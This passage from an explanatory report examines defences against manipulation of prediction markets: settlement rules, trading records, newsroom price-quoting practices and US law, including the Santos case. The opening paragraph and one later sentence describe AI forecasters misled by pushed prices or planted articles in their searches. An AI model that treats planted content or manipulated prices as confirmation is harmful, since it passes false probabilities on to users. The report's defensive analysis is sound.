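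A forecaster that relies on the market price will correct it less. If it gives equal weight to its own estimate of 50% and a market price that someone has pushed to 60%, it arrives at 55%, so the price looks 5 points too high instead of 10. AIA Forecaster's developers blocked the largest prediction markets from its searches, so it can make an estimate before seeing the price. That helps when someone has moved the price by trading alone, but if a planted article misled the traders, the forecaster's search may return the same article.

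## What defences and laws exist, and how far do they reach?

Several partial defences can help keep fabricated signals from producing false probabilities. Platforms can write contracts that are harder to falsify, exchanges and regulators can look for suspicious trades, and newsrooms can check prices before quoting them. US law adds penalties, but mostly for people investigators can identify.

### Contracts that are harder to falsify

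The suspicious reading at Charles de Gaulle airport in April 2026 was a jump of 6°C in 12 minutes. No other station in the area recorded it, according to Goldenberg, and one trader collected $21,398 on a $119 bet. A contract that paid on the median of three stations would have been much harder to win this way. If the day's true highs were 18°C, 18.5°C and 19°C, and somebody raised the middle one to 24.5°C, the median would rise from 18.5°C to 19°C. Half a degree could still decide a close bet, but moving the median further would require tampering with a second station.

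A market that settles on a number can use the median of several sources. For a yes-or-no event, the rules can require two of three named sources to agree, but more sources mean more disputes, because the rules must also cover cases where one source reports a missile strike, another reports debris and the third reports nothing.

A longer measurement window also dilutes a false reading. If someone pushes a figure up by *d* for a time *t*, the average over a window of length *T* rises by only *d × t / T*. Polymarket's switch to a 60-second average in its bitcoin contracts is the best evidence that this works in practice. The method doesn't suit one-time events such as resignations. Someone who can keep false streams running for a month can also still win a monthly contract.

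Delaying a payout while the source checks its figures costs traders little. At 4% interest, holding back $1 million for three days costs the winners about $330 in total. Even one extra day would have helped in the Spotify case.

Deciding who can start a settlement delay is harder, because losing traders would have reason to ask for one every time. A platform could delay settlement only when the source says it is reviewing a figure, and set a date by which the delay must end. The rules would also have to separate fraud from honest revision. Statistical agencies often revise their figures, and a contract on the first published number should ignore those revisions.

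In March 2026, staff at the CFTC, the US federal derivatives regulator, issued an advisory on event contracts. O'Boyle (2026) reports in *Sports Contracts ‘Based On Actions Of Single Individual’ May Be Manipulation Risk* that the staff expect an exchange to name the data source for each contract and assess how well it resists manipulation. They consider sports contracts safer when the result depends on many players over a long period. The advisory is only guidance, though, and doesn't cover Polymarket's offshore venue.

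Goldenberg wants the CFTC to go further and require platforms to publish the sources they use to settle contracts, write down fallback procedures and monitor the sources for tampering. Goldenberg argues that platforms have built systems to watch trades but not the information used to settle them.

Better settlement rules do nothing about a false rumour whose author sells before resolution. Catching that person depends on the trading records.

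### What trading records reveal

Kalshi and Polymarket's offshore venue have nearly opposite blind spots:

| | Kalshi | Polymarket's offshore venue |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see each account's trades? | Kalshi and investigators | Anyone |
| Who knows the person behind an account? | Kalshi, which checks identities | Often nobody |
| Can a limit apply to each person? | Yes, unless people borrow accounts | Only to each wallet |
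| Can outside researchers look for manipulation? | Only in anonymous trade data | Yes, but usually without names |

A pseudonym doesn't always protect a trader. In April 2026, federal prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US special-forces soldier, with using his knowledge of the planned raid on Venezuela's president to win about $410,000 on Polymarket. The platforms cooperated with investigators, according to Goldenberg. But few people can have known about the raid in advance, which gives investigators a short list of suspects. They would have no such list for a fabricated poll, because anybody could invent one.

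Investigators will soon have more data from the regulated exchanges. On November 23, 2026, the CFTC approved a rule on how exchanges report trading in fully collateralised event contracts, in which traders put up the whole possible loss in advance (Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026)). The rule applies from January 29, 2027, and requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. The identity data could make it easier to spot one person trading on several exchanges, which no single exchange can see.

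Kalshi has also added its own checks. It now requires traders in sensitive markets to verify their employment, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*. Kalshi says it has blocked dozens of political staffers from trading on inside information, Michigan Public reports. These checks are aimed at insiders, so they could miss someone who forges a campaign memo without working for the campaign.

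A limit on each person's stake makes both kinds of cheating less profitable, although it also restricts traders who would correct a false price. In Ibrahim and Zaki's Polymarket data, a five-point price move typically came with $21,773 of trading. Under a $500 limit like the Iowa market's, a manipulator would need 44 accounts to trade that much. On Kalshi, the manipulator would have to find 44 people with identity documents, but on the offshore venue one person can open 44 wallets. The limit also reduces the reward for tampering. At 20 cents a share, $500 buys 2,500 "yes" shares, so someone who raises the chance of "yes" from 20% to 80% gains only $1,500 on average.

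The Atlantic Council recommends disclosure of large or coordinated positions in markets on elections, national security and systemically important companies. Publishing those positions immediately could help manipulators, because some traders already copy unusual bets on Polymarket. Reporting them confidentially to the regulator, or publishing them after a delay, would avoid this problem.

The Atlantic Council and Goldenberg want platforms to look for unusual trades that coincide with coordinated online campaigns. This is easiest when the trader posts under a real name. If a bot swarm spreads a story, Kalshi can identify the buyer and a social network may be able to identify the accounts' operator, but neither can match the two without the other's records.

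### Quoting a price without repeating an error

A newsroom or an AI system can't prevent a push on the price, but it can avoid passing one on. Suppose a contract trades at 20% all day except for a two-minute spike to 50%. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the 24-hour average is

*(1,438 × 20 + 2 × 50) / 1,440 = 20.04%*

A programme that quoted the live price during the spike would have told its viewers 50%.

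Averaging also slows the response to real news, which would make the average useless to election-night viewers. If the price jumps from 20% to 50% for a good reason and stays there, a 24-hour average is only 21.25% after one hour and 35% after 12 hours, and reaches 50% only after the full day.

The median price over the past hour is a reasonable compromise. It filters out a single spike shorter than 30 minutes and reflects genuine news after half an hour. It would probably have filtered out the spike from the false tariff headline of April 2025, which the White House denied 24 minutes after prices began to climb. Neither method helps against a distortion that lasts for days, as the pushes on Manifold did.

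The average should give equal weight to each minute rather than to each dollar traded. If half of the day's trading took place during the two-minute spike, an average weighted by volume would be 35%, and a manipulator could raise it further by trading more. A newsroom could also report both numbers, as in "50% now, 20% on average over the past day", so that readers can see that something has just happened and editors have a reason to find out what.

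Readers also need to know how much money backs a price. The typical cost over the day of moving the price by five points is more useful for this than trading volume. Readers would interpret "36%, and $2,000 would move it to 41%" very differently from "36%" alone.

Comparing prices across platforms can expose an attempt to push the price on one of them. This works only when the contracts have the same deadline and rules, and it fails when a false report misleads traders everywhere. In that case, a newsroom has to trace the report to its origin and count independent sources rather than articles. An AI system should do the same, and should not treat a price rise as confirmation of a report that may have caused it. Filters that researchers have tried on AI forecasters gave only partial protection and also removed genuine news.

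The Atlantic Council asks news organisations to adopt standards for citing odds. It mentions CNBC's disclosure of its investment in Kalshi as an example, although CNBC has not always included the disclosure. ProPublica has barred its journalists from trading on prediction markets, according to Vincent. A reporter with an unpublished story could otherwise bet on the price change it will cause.

All of these standards are voluntary. Law360's *CFTC Warns Gambling-Style Prices Mislead Contracts Traders* reports that the CFTC has told exchanges to display clear prices and not to present them like gambling odds. That instruction covers only the exchanges' own displays.

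### The US ban on contracts that are easy to manipulate

The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on derivatives, allows an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". It also requires the exchange to monitor trading in real time for manipulation and price distortion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

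An exchange usually decides for itself whether its contracts comply with the law. It can "self-certify" a new contract by sending the CFTC a written statement of compliance at least one business day before trading starts. Exchanges listed an average of about five event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, but certified about 1,600 in 2025, according to a CFTC notice in the Federal Register (2026). O'Boyle explains that each certification can be a template for many separate markets, with the name of the team or game left blank.

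The CFTC can object, but it has little time to study each filing before trading begins. Older exchanges have complained that prediction markets exploit the filing procedure to launch contracts without explicit approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). The platforms earn money from popular contracts, so they have a reason to be generous when they assess their own contracts.

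The March advisory warned about contracts that depend on one person or a small group. Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) notes that many such contracts are still open for trading.

### Fraud, false reports and the Santos case

The main US defence against false information is CFTC Rule 180.1, which prohibits fraud and materially false or misleading statements in connection with a swap, a futures contract or a commodity sale. Event contracts on US exchanges are usually swaps, a broad legal category of derivatives. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a person violates the rule only by acting intentionally or recklessly, so an honest mistake doesn't count. The rule also doesn't require traders to reveal everything they know, so someone who commissions a genuine poll can keep it secret and bet on it.

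The same rule prohibits knowingly or recklessly sending a false report about market information or conditions that tends to affect a commodity's price. That could cover an invented poll, since the Act's definition of a commodity includes some future events. Nobody seems to have tested this in a prediction-market case. Another part of the Act bans manipulating prices through trading alone, but the government has traditionally had to prove that the price was artificial and that the trader intended it. That is difficult when the trader can say, as the French buyer of Trump contracts did, that the bet reflected an honest opinion.

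Goldenberg wrote in May 2026 that no case had tested these laws against manipulation off the platform. The CFTC brought one on July 31, against the former congressman George Santos. Kalshi had listed a contract on whether Santos would attend the State of the Union address on February 24. According to Akin, Santos began buying "yes" on February 12, and on February 22 he asked his followers on X which suit to wear to the speech. The price rose sharply within hours, and he sold at a profit.

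On the 23rd, he wrote that his trip had become "a nightmare", and the price of "yes" fell. He then posted a video insisting he would attend, and it rose again. About 40 minutes later he began buying "no", which was cheap because Kalshi's odds that he would attend were close to 75% on the eve of the speech (Fortune, 2026). The next day he posted that he was watching the speech from an airport, the price of "no" jumped, and he sold again.

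The CFTC found that Santos had made misleading statements to move the price. He agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay a penalty of the same amount and stop trading on regulated exchanges for three years. Kalshi had noticed and investigated the trades before referring them to the CFTC, according to the law firm Foley (2026). Kalshi later banned Santos for life and fined him $71,356, as WNYC's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life* reports.

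The Santos case is the best-documented example of someone using misleading posts to profit from an event contract, but it leaves some legal questions open. Santos settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the CFTC's argument. His control over the event was also central to the charge. An outsider who bought contracts, published an invented poll and then sold to traders who believed it would be deceiving them in much the same way, and the wording of Rule 180.1 plausibly covers that. It would be harder to bring a case against a hoaxer or content farm that never trades, because the government would have to show that the deception was connected with a swap.

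The penalties also deter people only if they expect to be caught fairly often. Suppose a manipulator expects to make $17,500, but must return it and pay another $17,500 if the CFTC finds out. The scheme breaks even when the chance of detection is 50%. Adding Kalshi's fine lowers that break-even chance to about 16%. The exchange's own fine therefore matters, although these sums leave out legal costs and embarrassment. The owner of an anonymous wallet on the offshore venue faces no such fine unless somebody can identify them.

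Kalshi's rules are also broader than the law. Rule 5.17(z) bars anyone with influence over an event from trading on it, "no matter the scale", even if they deceive nobody. Kalshi used this rule against a candidate for governor of California who had bet on his own race. It took his $246.36 profit and added a $2,000 penalty, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Read literally, the rule would bar every voter from trading on an election in which they can vote. Kalshi presumably doesn't intend that, but traders have to guess where it would draw the line.

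### Federal rules, state lawsuits and European bans

The Act also lets the CFTC block event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it decides they are contrary to the public interest. On December 4, 2026, it approved a final rule on how to make that decision. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the CFTC will weigh benefits, such as hedging and better price information, against the risks of manipulation and inside information. A review must begin within 10 days of a contract's listing and can last up to 90 days, so a contract on whether one country will attack another next week could expire before a full review ends. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

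This test may not apply to election contracts. According to the legal site Free Writings (2026), the CFTC's June proposal listed election results among the subjects that would generally fall outside the rule.

Vincent reports that more than a dozen states have sued, mostly arguing that prediction markets are gambling, and that Arizona has filed a criminal case against Kalshi. The CFTC has sided with the platforms. Courts were split in July 2026 on whether federal law overrides state gambling law, according to the law firm Lowenstein. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reports that the CFTC has since proposed a rule that would state its "exclusive jurisdiction" over event contracts on sport, politics and culture. Judges will still have to decide whether the law gives it that power.

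Most European countries treat these markets as gambling, and many have banned or blocked Kalshi and Polymarket, according to Vincent. A national ban can reduce betting by residents, but it doesn't stop foreigners from betting on that country's elections or weather station readings, or residents from reading the odds on a news site.

### Ban them, trust them or watch them?

Existing law doesn't clearly prohibit betting on elections, though Amanda Fischer, policy chief at Better Markets, told Michigan Public that it does. Better Markets campaigns for stricter financial regulation and wants to end election contracts. The Act's list of suspect subjects doesn't mention elections, so opponents have to argue that these contracts fall under gaming, illegal activity or something similar, and Kalshi defeated the CFTC in court over its election contracts in 2024.

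Fischer's practical argument is stronger. Regulators usually catch manipulators afterwards, and if a false price misled donors or voters, nobody can rerun the election. A ban would remove election odds from regulated US exchanges, and probably from some broadcasts. But trading could move to offshore platforms, where customers are harder to identify, and newsrooms could still quote their prices. A ban would also not cover contracts on wars, company chiefs or music charts.

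Kalshi describes its markets as a filter for misinformation, and their small reaction to the fake Bass poll fits that description. The Santos contract, also on Kalshi, is a counterexample because its price rose and fell with a series of misleading posts. Traders had good reason to believe Santos, since nobody knew more about his plans.

The Atlantic Council would keep the markets and add disclosure, monitoring and newsroom standards. It also wants security agencies to include prediction markets in their assessments of foreign influence. This seems the most practical of the three positions because it deals with quoted prices as well as trading. However, disclosure of large positions wouldn't catch a manipulator who moves a thin market with a few thousand dollars, or a propagandist who publicizes a convenient jump in the odds without trading. The main protection against both is an editor who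 checks how long the price has held and how much money it took to move it.
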